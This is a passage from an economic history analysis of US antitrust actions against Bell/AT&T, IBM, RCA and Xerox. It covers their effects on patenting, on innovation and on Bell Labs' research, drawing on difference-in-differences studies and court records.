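Applications rose by 3.0 a year in the Bell categories and 0.5 in the others, so the estimated effect is 2.5 a year. But the Bell categories had more than four times as many applications to begin with. If they had grown by the same percentage as the others, about 24 percent, they would have reached 12.0 instead of 12.7, which leaves an effect of 0.7, or about 6 percent. The extra growth also started in 1953, before anyone expected free patents, though transistor licensing may explain some of that. The citation results don't have the problem of unequal starting levels, because the Bell patents and their matches started at the same level.

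### Why telephones gained so little

Almost all the extra citations came from inventions unrelated to telephone equipment. Other companies could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market, and the subcommittee came to the same conclusion. Watzinger and colleagues checked whether opportunities for new telephone inventions had simply run out, and found no sign of this in Bell's own patenting.

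They conclude that compulsory licensing can't open a market if the dominant firm also controls the customers. That seems right for telephones. In other industries, it is harder to say how much of the gain came from free patents, because the decree also permanently barred Bell from competing there. A small company making measuring instruments might have welcomed that protection as much as the licence. General Electric and RCA got the same protection without any new licences and cited Bell's patents no more than before, which suggests that the licences mattered more. But those companies had less reason to fear competition from Bell.

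### What the transistor licences did

Nagler and colleagues used the same method to study the licences of 1952. They matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with similar patents from other owners. After 1952 the transistor patents received about 135 percent more citations than the comparison group, compared with an effect of 17 percent for Bell's patents in general. When the decree cut the royalty to zero in 1956, citations did not rise further. Apparently companies had needed a licence on standard terms, and a 2 percent royalty deterred few of them.

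The size of the effect is quite uncertain. In a 2017 study, the same research group counted more patents as transistor patents and found an increase of 52 percent. A bigger difficulty is that no other invention was comparable to the transistor. The most-cited patents in the comparison group include an RCA television apparatus, a spark plug that also injects fuel and a method for cleaning metal strip. These may have matched the transistor patents in citations before 1952, but they lacked the transistor's potential to transform electronics.

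To get around this, the researchers compared how often different groups cited the same transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications jumped, while those from General Electric, RCA and IBM, which already had licensing agreements with Bell, rose much less. If the increase had come only from engineers noticing how useful the transistor was, these companies should have been among the first to react. This comparison is the best evidence that access made a difference.

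It is less clear whether the teaching or the licences contributed more to the increase. Companies that attended the courses cited the transistor patents about seven times as often as the comparison group would suggest, but Bell had selected them or they had chosen to attend, so they would have been interested in the transistor anyway. Companies that neither attended a course nor held one of the first licences produced 60 percent of the total increase. Some of them bought licences later, as Sony did, and they could all read the cookbook.

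Nagler and colleagues also can't tell whether the licences led to more inventions or only to earlier ones. They think someone would probably have invented the integrated circuit without the licences, but that Kilby probably wouldn't have done so by 1959. Even a few years' head start was valuable in the history of computing.

### What the ban on Bell may have cost

Mark Jamison, an economist who studies regulation, has the opposite worry about the decree. In *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, Jamison (2026) points out that the government restricted Bell in the same year as the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name and which Claude Shannon of Bell Labs helped organise. A second decree that year restricted IBM. Jamison thinks officials were focused on telephones and punch-card machines and could not foresee that computing and communications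 would merge. He concedes that it is "impossible to know" whether the decrees slowed artificial intelligence, since "history does not provide control groups".

He is right about the overall effect on computing, but there is evidence about some of the possible damage. Bell did not cut back its research, and Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its costs, so it had little reason to economise. Bell's patent output grew slightly more slowly than that of other companies in the same fields. Bell also built on its own older patents less, which offset about 30 percent of the extra citations from everyone else. It moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could now enter.

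The settlement's larger harm, if there was one, was that it kept Bell from selling some products. In 1954 Bell Labs had built TRADIC, one of the first computers to use transistors, for the Air Force. After 1956 Bell could still build computers for the government, but it couldn't sell them to banks or airlines. Western Electric could make transistors for the telephone network but not for the radio and computer companies that wanted them. In 1959 two Bell researchers invented the MOSFET, the kind of transistor found in nearly all modern chips, but other companies turned it into a commercial product. Bell did little with it at first, and might have moved faster if it had had outside customers.

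The loss from keeping Bell out was probably small in chips, because dozens of companies were already competing to make them and several had learned how from Bell. It may have been much larger in computers, because IBM dominated that market in the 1960s and few companies besides Bell had the money and engineers to challenge it. But a telephone monopoly that sold computers could have hidden some of their cost in telephone bills and undercut its competitors. AT&T lost a lot of money on computers once it was allowed to sell them in the 1980s, though by then it was entering the market decades late.

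Jamison's point about foresight is stronger than his point about lost research. The decree had no end date, and by 1980 customers were connecting computers to the telephone network, which also ran on computers. The FCC wanted AT&T to sell terminals and data services through a separate subsidiary. The Justice Department believed that the decree prohibited this, so AT&T risked breaking the law whether it obeyed the FCC or not. AT&T asked the court in New Jersey what the decree meant, and in 1981 Biunno ruled that it could go ahead, but warned that many devices would be hard to classify. For example, AT&T could sell a smoke alarm that called the fire station, but perhaps not one that only made a noise.

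## The breakup of the Bell System and the decline of Bell Labs

In 1974 the Justice Department sued the Bell System again, and this suit led to a breakup. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984, and kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs. Other companies then patented more in telecommunications, and the industry as a whole probably became more inventive. Bell Labs did well for several years but had lost most of its basic research by 2008. The breakup contributed to this loss by ending the arrangement under which telephone customers paid for the research, although the telecommunications slump after 2000 caused the fastest decline.

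### Outside equipment reaches the network

Bell's local companies could cut off customers who attached anything to their telephones that Bell had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone Corporation sold a cup that snapped onto the telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. The company complained to the FCC in 1948. Seven years later the FCC sided with Bell, on the grounds that the cup made the speaker's voice quieter and less clear. A federal appeals court reversed the FCC's decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). Judge Bazelon pointed out that Bell let customers cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which had much the same effect. He held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

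The Carterfone was a cradle that connected a telephone to a two-way radio. AT&T banned it along with other outside devices, arguing that outside suppliers would slow the network's development by resisting any change that made their products obsolete. The FCC disagreed in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), reasoning that AT&T could revise its technical standards whenever it liked and suppliers would have to keep up. It struck down the whole ban, so customers could connect any device that did no harm.

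AT&T then required other companies' equipment to connect to the network through a protective device that AT&T supplied. According to Greene, the evidence indicated that these devices were overpriced and often late, and that AT&T did not require them for identical equipment it sold itself. The FCC replaced the devices with a certification system in the late 1970s. At trial, AT&T could not prove that the network had suffered any harm.

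### The suit and the settlement

By 1974 Bell served about 82 percent of U.S. telephones and carried more than 90 percent of interstate calls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint*. The government accused Bell of obstructing rival carriers that needed to connect to its local lines, and of making its local companies buy nearly all their equipment from Western Electric. The government asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, as it had in 1949, and to separate the long-distance network from some or all of the local companies.

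The Defense Department again objected. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* describes how a task force from several cabinet departments recommended that President Reagan drop the case. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused. He feared that AT&T would use its steady profits from regulated local service to undercut competitors in other businesses, and wanted to put the monopoly and the competitive businesses in separate companies.

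The trial began in January 1981. That September, Greene declined to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed Bell had broken the law "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T's managers now expected to lose. They cared most about keeping Western Electric and Bell Labs, so they offered to give up the local companies, which were much less profitable. The two sides settled the case on January 8, 1982, and Greene approved the agreement in August after making ten changes.

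| | What it kept | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs | Publish electronically over its own lines, for seven years |
| The 22 local companies, grouped into seven "Baby Bells" | Local service, the Yellow Pages and the Bell name | Carry calls between calling areas, provide information services or manufacture equipment |

The Baby Bells also had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. History of Computer Communications describes how Greene changed the settlement so that they could sell telephones but not make them. In return, AT&T was released from the 1956 decree and could sell computers. Most newspapers reported the settlement as a victory for AT&T.

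Nobody in the government meant the breakup to slow telecommunications, but some people who commented on the settlement asked Greene to forbid AT&T from using satellites and microwave towers to reach customers directly. They feared this would leave the Baby Bells with obsolete wires. Greene refused, partly because other carriers had the same technology. He also thought the court could not halt the electronic revolution "any more than the Luddites could stop the industrial revolution".

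### Did the breakup increase invention?

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the breakup's effect on patents by American inventors. They counted one of the Patent Office's narrow technology groups as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared the 232 affected groups with 6,144 others from the same 75 broader subclasses. The digital transmission subclass, for instance, includes error detection, which they counted as affected, and Morse code, which they did not.

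Patenting in the affected and unaffected groups followed similar trends from 1970 until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990 the affected groups gained an average of 14.2 extra patents a year in each subclass, or

14.2 × 75 = 1,065 patents a year.

That is an increase of 19 percent, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. The increase equals 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors in those years.

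More than half of the increase came from companies that already held patents in the same subclass, and 37 percent came from companies or inventors with no earlier patents. The breakup seems to have helped mainly by giving capable companies someone to sell to. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. Some of the new competitors were foreign, and by 1988 an American trade surplus in telecommunications equipment had become a deficit of $2.6 billion.

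The number of patents could also have risen because patents became more valuable. In 1982 Congress created a specialist court for patent appeals, which gave companies in every field more reason to file. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore looked at research spending by 78 companies outside the Bell System. Telecommunications companies raised this spending from about 4 percent of sales to 6 percent in 1983, while other electronics and communications companies had no similar increase. Leaving out software and data patents, which new rules had encouraged, lowered the estimated increase in patents only from 19 to 16 percent. The affected groups had more patents to begin with, a problem that weakened one of the results on the 1956 decree, but comparing proportional growth instead gave similar results here.

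The comparison group, which is treated as unaffected by the breakup, includes data packet routing and data network security because Bell had hardly patented in packet switching by 1974. Yet both fields became central to the internet. If the breakup helped these fields too, its true effect was larger than 19 percent.

Watzinger and Schnitzer also report a 15 percent rise in oil-related patents after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, and take this as a sign that the Bell result was no coincidence. The evidence from oil is much weaker. Early patent records rarely name the owner, so Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a field as oil-related if a patent filed in it between 1931 and 1940 had "oil" in its title or its owner's name. This method selects fields that mattered to oil companies 20 years after the breakup, and those fields would probably have grown without it. Americans also bought millions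 of cars in the 1910s and 1920s, which may have increased oil-related patenting.

### Productivity among equipment makers

The breakup also changed which factories made telephone equipment. Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation, mostly because capital moved to more productive plants.

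Suppose one plant makes ten telephones a day per machine and another makes five, and each has 100 machines. The industry averages 7.5. If the better plant grows to 180 machines and the worse one shrinks to 20, the average becomes

(180 × 10 + 20 × 5) / 200 = 9.5,

a gain of 27 percent, though neither plant has improved. Something similar happened here. In an earlier version of the paper, Olley and Pakes (1992) reported that the average plant's productivity grew no faster than before. Unproductive plants shrank or closed while productive ones expanded.

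This fits the government's claim that Western Electric's guaranteed customers had protected inefficient production. But it doesn't establish how much the breakup itself contributed, because the industry was "gradually deregulated between the late 1960s and early 1980s" (Earle, 2016). The Carterfone decision and the rules that followed it also contributed.

### What Bell Labs produced and who paid for it

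AI Impacts cites the breakup among its precedents for stopping AI. It suggests that the breakup destroyed an "unusually prolific center of innovation" and that some technologies may never have been invented as a result. Bell Labs' record between 1945 and 1980 was indeed unusual. Its staff invented the transistor, the photovoltaic cell, the charge-coupled device (the sensor in early digital cameras), the Unix operating system and the C programming language. Claude Shannon worked out information theory there, and two radio astronomers discovered the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Watzinger and Schnitzer count nine Nobel Prizes for work at Bell Labs.

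Telephone customers paid for much of this research. Each local company paid AT&T a fee under a "license contract" in return for the benefits of Bell's research, and regulators let the company recover the fee through telephone bills. According to Greene, these contracts were the main source of AT&T's research money. In 1974 Bell Labs had a budget of more than $500 million for telecommunications research and development. Bell served about 113 million telephones, so the budget came to roughly $4.40 per telephone, or a little over 2 percent of Bell's revenue from telephone service.

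This arrangement suited long-term research well. Customers had no other phone company to switch to, so revenue kept coming in during recessions. AT&T could also expect to be running the network 30 years later, and owned so much of the network that it could use almost any advance in electronics or materials somewhere.

A monopoly had less reason to turn inventions into products. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected people to make fewer calls if someone might record them.

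### Bell Labs after 1984

Greene knew that the breakup might harm Bell Labs. The government had at times proposed separating all or part of it from AT&T. He thought this could damage research, because Bell Labs scientists had benefited from contact with the companies that made and used telephone equipment. The settlement kept Bell Labs with Western Electric and the long-distance network. Greene expected research to continue much as before, since the Baby Bells would be Western Electric's largest potential customers and AT&T would need good products to sell to them.

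This argument is sound for product development but has little bearing on basic research. A company that has to win an order from a Baby Bell next year has an excellent reason to improve its exchanges, but very little reason to do research on subjects such as the early universe. The license contracts ended with the breakup, so AT&T had to pay for research from its earnings in competitive markets.

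For several years Greene appeared to be right. A few thousand Bell Labs employees moved to Bellcore, a new laboratory that the Baby Bells owned jointly, but AT&T's spending on research and development rose from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a *Fortune* article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. After inflation, the increase was nearly a fifth. About 10 percent of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research. Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, said that ideas were becoming products about 30 percent faster, though he had an interest in presenting the lab favorably.

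Bell Labs' patents followed a similar pattern. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successor companies with a synthetic Bell, a weighted average of IBM (49 percent), Kodak (40 percent) and General Electric (11 percent) chosen to match Bell's patenting before 1982. The successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than the synthetic Bell, a drop equal to 24 percent of Bell's earlier average. But they filed more patents that ranked among the most cited tenth for their technology and year, about 16 more a year than a second synthetic Bell, a rise of 37 percent.

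The 24 percent fall may be an overestimate. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, it would have raised the synthetic Bell's patenting and made the real Bell's fall look larger than it was.

Watzinger and Schnitzer also cite four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the main prize in computer science, for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, but some of that work came before the breakup. One of the Nobel Prizes was for a discovery about electrons in strong magnetic fields that Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui had made by early 1982, almost two years before the breakup took effect. Robert Tarjan did much of the work behind his Turing Award in the early 1970s, before he joined Bell Labs. Still, Bell Labs could do first-rate science for some years after the breakup. Steven Chu developed a method of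 cooling atoms with lasers there in 1985, and Yann LeCun developed neural networks for reading handwriting after arriving in 1988.

The bigger changes came in the 1990s, as managers tied research more closely to AT&T's businesses. Then in 1996 AT&T split itself up. The Baby Bells were about to compete with AT&T for long-distance calls and were reluctant to buy equipment from a competitor, so AT&T turned its manufacturing business into a separate company, Lucent Technologies. Lucent took most of Bell Labs, and AT&T kept roughly a quarter of the researchers. No court ordered the split, but it separated most of Bell Labs from the telephone service business. Greene had thought the link between them worth preserving.

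Lucent prospered until telephone companies stopped buying its equipment. Its revenue fell from $21.3 billion in 2001 to $8.5 billion in 2003, and it laid off tens of thousands of people. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. By the summer of 2008 only four scientists at Bell Labs still worked on fundamental physics, and that August Alcatel-Lucent announced it was leaving basic science. Nokia has owned Bell Labs since 2016.

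The telephone companies partly reassembled. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree's restrictions, and the Baby Bells began to merge. One of them, SBC, bought two others, then bought AT&T for $16 billion in 2005 and took its name, but Bell Labs was not part of the combined company.

### How much of the decline did the breakup cause?

The merger with Alcatel came 24 years after the 1982 settlement, so other causes may have contributed to the decline of Bell Labs. Large American companies were generally cutting basic research as shareholders demanded quicker returns and foreign competition grew, including companies that no court had broken up. General Electric gave away RCA's main laboratory in 1987, soon after buying RCA. IBM cut research after heavy losses in the early 1990s, and Xerox spun off its Palo Alto laboratory in 2002.

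Bell Labs nevertheless lost more than the general retreat can explain. IBM still has a large research division that does basic science. So does NTT, the Japanese telephone company, which stayed under common ownership and has more than 2,000 researchers, although Japanese law required it to do research until 2024. Two companies are a small comparison group, but both kept a broad and fairly stable business to pay for their laboratories.

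The 1984 breakup and the 1996 split gradually deprived Bell Labs of stable funding. Before 1984 its money came mostly from local telephone bills, which people pay in good years and bad. After 1984 it came from long-distance calls and equipment, and after 1996 most of the laboratory depended on equipment alone. Equipment sales fluctuate far more than telephone bills, so the slump of 2001 was disastrous for Lucent in a way it would not have been for the old Bell System.

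The slump was partly connected to the breakup. In the late 1990s competing carriers borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable along the same routes, and Lucent lent some of them money to buy its equipment. A monopoly would have had little reason to build the same route several times.

But AT&T could not have kept its old position even without the breakup. Courts had already required it to connect MCI, a rival long-distance carrier, and competition would have cut the price of long-distance calls. AT&T would have kept its local monopolies for longer, along with the license contracts that came with them. Basic research at Bell Labs would probably still have shrunk, but more slowly, so AI Impacts' word "destroyed" overstates the breakup's effect.

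### What patents leave out

The patent study doesn't settle whether the country lost valuable research. It ends in 1990, six years before Lucent existed. More importantly, much of what made Bell Labs special doesn't show up in patents. Of the seven achievements on AI Impacts' list, only three (the transistor, the photovoltaic cell and the charge-coupled device) were the sort of thing companies then routinely patented. The other four include the discovery of cosmic background radiation, which couldn't be patented, and information theory, which Shannon simply published.

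Watzinger and Schnitzer report that Bell filed about 450 patents a year from 1970 to 1981, of which 42.5 were among the most cited tenth. That is 9.5 percent, slightly below the 10 percent expected of an ordinary set of patents. It is much more likely that this measure misses what people admired about Bell Labs than that the laboratory was average. The measure ranks patents within their own field and year, and it gives a breakthrough like the transistor the same weight as any other patent in the top tenth.

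There is some evidence that American patents have changed in kind as well as number. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey, includes a 2017 study by Funk and Owen-Smith of 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005. They measured whether later inventors who cited a patent also cited the older work it built on. If later inventors cited only the patent, it had probably replaced the older work. By this measure, the average patent became less disruptive over the period. The breakup can't have been the main cause, because the trend covers many fields that had nothing to do with telephones. But the trend shows that the number of patents can rise while fundamental advances become fewer.

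Total invention in telecommunications probably rose after 1984, while one kind of long-term research eventually declined. It is hard to say which mattered more, because a thousand extra patents a year is a large and fairly certain gain, while the loss consists of discoveries that nobody made. The loss could easily be greater if the old Bell Labs would have produced one more invention as important as the transistor by now.

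Regulators could have broken up AT&T and kept a small charge on telephone bills to pay for its basic research. If that research took a tenth of AT&T's research budget in 1984, it cost about $200 million, so the charge would have been less than $2 a year for each telephone that Bell had served.

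## Antitrust cases against RCA, IBM and Xerox

Besides suing Bell, the American government brought antitrust cases against the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which collected a royalty on nearly every radio and television; IBM, which dominated computers; and Xerox, which was the only maker of plain-paper copiers throughout the 1960s. RCA and Xerox had to share their patents, and IBM had to sell machines it had previously only rented. Critics say the orders against RCA and Xerox let Japan take over two American industries. This is partly right about copiers, but American television makers had bigger problems than RCA's settlement. A later suit to break up IBM ended after thirteen years with no verdict, though it probably led a separate software industry to develop sooner.

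### RCA's patent package

General Electric set up RCA in 1919 at the Navy's request, and RCA soon controlled the patents of the main American radio companies. In the 1920s it licensed other manufacturers only if they used RCA's vacuum tubes, according to EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure*. A consent decree in 1932 made General Electric and Westinghouse sell their RCA shares, but RCA kept licensing its patents. Time reported that by 1954 RCA had about 10,000 patents on making radios and televisions, and that its competitors paid it a royalty on almost every set.

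The Justice Department sued RCA that year over its "package" licence, which covered the entire collection of patents for a single price. It did not accuse RCA of monopolising the manufacture of sets. Suppose a manufacturer paid RCA 2 percent of the price of each set and then wanted to use an independent inventor's better tuner. It would have to pay the inventor and still owe RCA the full 2 percent, because using fewer RCA patents did not reduce the fee. The department thought this discouraged other companies from doing research.

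In 1958 a grand jury added criminal charges, which RCA did not contest, and a judge fined it $100,000. On October 28 RCA accepted a consent decree in the civil case. The decree made about 12,000 existing patents free to use. RCA put its 100 best colour television patents into a pool, free to any company that either contributed its own colour patents or had none. It could charge a reasonable royalty on new inventions, but for ten years it had to license them to anyone who applied.

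The decree changed less than one might expect from these terms, because RCA had already stopped charging for most of the patents. Royalties had brought in more than $20 million a year, according to the trade weekly Television Digest (1958). In September 1957 RCA paid $10 million to settle an eleven-year court fight with Zenith, another manufacturer. RCA promptly offered most other licensees new terms, with no royalty on black-and-white sets. Several licensees told Television Digest that the decree made little immediate difference. But the new terms ran for only five years and did not make colour patents free, so without the decree RCA might have started charging again in 1962.

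### Did the decree send television to Japan?

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that the antitrust case against RCA helped Japanese manufacturers defeat their American competitors. In his account, once RCA could no longer charge American companies for licenses, its licensing income depended on foreign companies, so it sold its technology to the Japanese manufacturers.

The decree probably made RCA keener to find foreign licensees, but it still let RCA charge royalties in the US on new inventions, and on all patents in fields such as computers and tape recorders. RCA had also licensed Japanese companies before the decree, including Hayakawa, later renamed Sharp, which signed an agreement in 1952.

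A less familiar part of the decree may have mattered more. It barred RCA from granting licences on the understanding that the licensee would limit its exports. Television Digest reported that the government had accused RCA and several foreign companies of agreeing not to export radio equipment to each other's home markets. Without the decree's ban, RCA might have collected royalties from Japanese companies while keeping their sets out of the United States. A similar strategy worked for a while in western Europe, where the German company Telefunken, which owned patents on the PAL colour system, used its licences to hold back Japanese imports in the 1970s.

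Other explanations of the American decline focus on Japan. The blogger kwharbaugh (2005) describes in *The Destruction of the American Television Industry* how the Japanese trade ministry made consumer electronics a priority in the early 1960s. Japan's competition regulator exposed collusion among television makers but let them keep meeting every month. Zenith and another American manufacturer claimed that the Japanese companies used high prices at home to fund sales at a loss in the United States. The US Supreme Court was sceptical in 1986, because it made little sense for the companies to lose money for two decades pursuing a monopoly they still did not have.

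RCA also made expensive mistakes. In the 1960s it branched out into publishing, education and car rentals, according to Warner and Engstrom's *RCA A historical perspective*. It tried to compete with IBM in computers, gave up in 1971 and wrote off $490 million. Adjusted for inflation, that equals about 17 years of its old royalties. But bad management at RCA can't explain why Zenith, which concentrated on televisions, also declined.

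Japanese manufacturers hurt both companies by making cheap, reliable sets. They moved quickly to transistors, which Bell had licensed to them, and to automated assembly. RCA's licences gave them a good start in colour, and the decree made it somewhat easier for them to sell in the United States. But American manufacturers could use RCA's patents too, mostly for free, so access to them can't have been the main Japanese advantage.

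### IBM has to sell its machines

IBM settled an earlier antitrust case on January 25, 1956, the day after Bell settled its own. The government had accused IBM of monopolising the punch-card machines that businesses used to process records. IBM rented these machines out and refused to sell them, so there were no second-hand machines to hold down its prices. A competitor needed enough money to build machines and then wait years for the rent to cover their cost. Jamison notes that renting also kept IBM in constant contact with its customers.

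The decree required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for rent. It also had to license its patents on punch-card machines and computers, according to Trade Regulation Reporter's *United States v. International Business Machines*. Leasing companies later bought IBM computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged. But IBM still dominated the computer business in the mid-1960s, so the decree evidently did not restore much competition.

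Crandall and Elzinga (2016) were more critical of this kind of order. They studied ten well-known cases, including IBM's, in which the government restricted a company's conduct without breaking it up. They found that some of the orders achieved nothing beyond their legal costs and that others probably left consumers worse off. The IBM decree dated from 1956, but the government didn't agree to phase out its remaining terms until 1996, and the phase-out was to take five years. The court found that the situation had "changed drastically" since 1956.

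### Why IBM started charging for software

On January 17, 1969, the last working day of President Johnson's administration, the Justice Department sued IBM again. It accused the company of monopolising general-purpose business computers and asked the court to break it up.

At the time, the price of an IBM computer included programs, maintenance and staff training. This practice, called bundling, made it hard for companies that sold only software to compete. Suppose IBM rents out a computer for $10,000 a month with a payroll program included, and an independent company offers a better program for $500 a month. A customer will buy it only if it is worth $500 a month more than IBM's. If IBM charges $400 for its own program and takes $400 off the price of the computer, the independent program needs to be worth only $100 more.

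In June 1969 IBM announced that it would price some programs and most services separately. It is unclear whether the government's suit prompted the change, because people who were involved disagree about whether IBM had announced the plan before the suit. In a discussion published by the Computer History Museum (2013), Martin Goetz, whose software company also sued IBM in 1969, recalled that IBM had announced nothing when the Justice Department sued. Burton Grad, who served on IBM's unbundling task force, replied that IBM's chairman, Tom Watson, had announced the plan in December 1968.

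If Grad is right, the suit itself can't have prompted the decision. The threat of a suit could have, since the Justice Department had been investigating IBM since 1967. The Computer History Museum's *Grad, Burton and Hugh Williams oral history* (1985) is an interview with Grad and a colleague from the task force. Its catalogue entry describes how IBM first saw unbundling as "a legal necessity" and later as a business opportunity.

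Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that IBM would probably have unbundled anyway, since computer companies often bundle products and then separate them again. IBM had good commercial reasons to unbundle, as programs were becoming more expensive to write and customers who needed few of them were subsidizing customers who needed many. These reasons make it likely that IBM would have unbundled sometime in the 1970s, but they don't explain why it did so in 1969. Legal pressure probably brought the change forward by a few years. Goetz's company was already selling programs, so unbundling did not create the software industry, but it gave independent companies a much better chance of competing with IBM.

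### Thirteen years without a verdict

The IBM trial opened on May 19, 1975, according to History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn*. The Altair 8800, the first successful personal computer, had come out four months earlier. The case produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript and cost the Justice Department $1 million to $2 million a year, according to Levy and Weizer's *System Error*. On January 8, 1982, the day AT&T agreed to be broken up, William Baxter dropped the IBM suit as "without merit".

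By then, IBM had lost some of its dominance without a verdict. IT Review's *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* adds that rulings in private suits against AT&T and Kodak had weakened the government's legal position.

Scherer (2005), in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*, reviewed seven famous monopoly cases and concluded that courts are capable of judging them but take far too long. In the meantime, he argued, secure monopolies tend to delay innovation. For example, around 1909 William Burton, an employee of Standard Oil's Indiana company, found a way to get much more petrol from each barrel of crude. Headquarters thought the process too dangerous and refused to spend $1 million on it, and the Indiana company went ahead only after the breakup of Standard Oil made it independent. This argument is weaker for computers, because IBM kept bringing out new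 machines while it waited for a verdict and had many more competitors by 1982.

The suit made IBM more careful. In the 1970s IBM gave its employees a booklet on business conduct that explained the theory of antitrust and reprinted the 1956 judgment, which ran to about 30 pages. The suit may also have kept prices up. According to Reason's *IBM* (1974), the government complained that IBM brought out low-profit machines where competitors were doing well, and asked the court to stop it from making equipment that was unlikely to earn its usual profit. That complaint gave IBM a reason not to cut prices. Levy and Weizer argue that the suit did make computers more expensive.

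The most important effect may have been on personal computers. IBM launched its PC in August 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and it let Microsoft sell the system to other manufacturers. Companies such as Compaq soon sold computers that ran the same programs. IBM might well have demanded exclusive rights, or tried to buy Microsoft, if it had not been on trial. But it also wanted a product within about a year, which meant using existing parts, and it expected PCs to be a fairly small business. Truth on the Market adds that IBM was organised to sell to governments and large companies, whereas PC makers sold to consumers and small businesses.

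If fear of the suit was the main thing holding IBM back, it should have become bolder after the suit ended in January 1982, and to some extent it did. It bought 12 percent of Intel that December. In 1987 it tried to regain control of the PC with a design that competitors could not freely copy, but most customers kept buying compatible machines from other companies. By then it was too late to undo the contract with Microsoft, so even a little extra caution in 1980 could have done IBM great harm. But the commercial reasons seem sufficient to explain the contract, and there is little direct evidence that lawyers shaped it.

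### The Xerox order

In 1938, Chester Carlson invented xerography, which uses static electricity and dry powder to print an image. Turning it into the Xerox 914, a copier that was easy to operate and needed no special paper, took two decades and cost more than Xerox's total earnings in the 1950s. After the launch in 1959, Xerox's annual sales grew 25-fold in nine years. The company built up more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to other makers of plain-paper copiers. Xerox sued IBM when IBM introduced one in 1970, and sued Litton, another American company, in 1972.

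The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought its own case against Xerox in late 1972. According to *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023), the agency charged that Xerox had so many overlapping patents that competitors could hardly tell what they were allowed to build, and that it held some patents only to keep others out. The FTC also objected to Xerox's pricing, including its refusal to sell machines outright.

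Xerox settled with the FTC in 1975, agreeing to license all its copier patents, in the United States and abroad, and to drop its infringement suits. Each competitor got three licences for free and paid royalties of at most 1.5 percent of its revenue on the rest. The order also covered new patents issued until 1981. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), an essay from a Washington think tank, adds that Xerox had to hand over blueprints and technical specifications. The FTC left most of Xerox's pricing practices alone.

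More than a dozen companies entered the American market in the 1970s, including Kodak, Canon and Ricoh. Prices fell by more than 30 percent between 1972 and 1977. ITIF says Xerox's market share fell from about 95 percent to less than 14 percent within four years of the order. Mamrak reports a similar fall, from nearly 100 percent to less than 20 percent by 1977, but specifies that this is the share of net new placements, meaning machines installed minus machines removed.

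A company's share of new copiers falls much faster than its share of all the copiers in use. Suppose offices have 1,000 copiers, 950 of them from Xerox, and add another 200, of which 40 are from Xerox. Xerox's share of the new machines is 20 percent, but it still has 990 of the 1,200 copiers in use, or more than 80 percent. Xerox's 95 percent share in 1972 was a share of revenue, so it isn't comparable with the later figures.

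Some of the competition also started before the order. IBM and Litton were already selling plain-paper copiers, and Canon had launched one of its own design in Japan in 1970.

### Who used Xerox's patents

Mamrak used difference-in-differences to measure the change in invention, comparing 313 narrow technology categories that contained at least one of the licensed Xerox patents with 1,897 related categories that contained none. For each additional percentage point of a category's patents that Xerox held, other companies filed about 0.19 more patent applications a year in that category after 1975. That is about two more a year in a category where Xerox held 10 percent of the patents, and 160 more a year across all categories.

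The estimates for each country can be converted in the same way, with the following approximate results.

| Home of the applicant | Extra applications a year | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 120 | 15 to 225 |
| United States | 25 | −40 to 90 |
| Other countries | 15 | −5 to 40 |
| All | 160 | 5 to 315 |

Japanese companies very likely gained. Mamrak found no statistically significant effect on American companies. ITIF treats this as evidence that the benefits went almost entirely to Japan, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a sizeable American gain or a small loss.

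Japanese patenting was growing quickly in many industries, so Mamrak compared Japanese companies with each other. Those with the most experience in copier technology increased their patenting much faster than the rest after 1975. The same pattern appears in patents filed in Japan, so these companies were not just registering old inventions in the United States. This is fairly good evidence that the order helped them, although copiers were a promising business for camera and electronics companies even without access to Xerox's patents.

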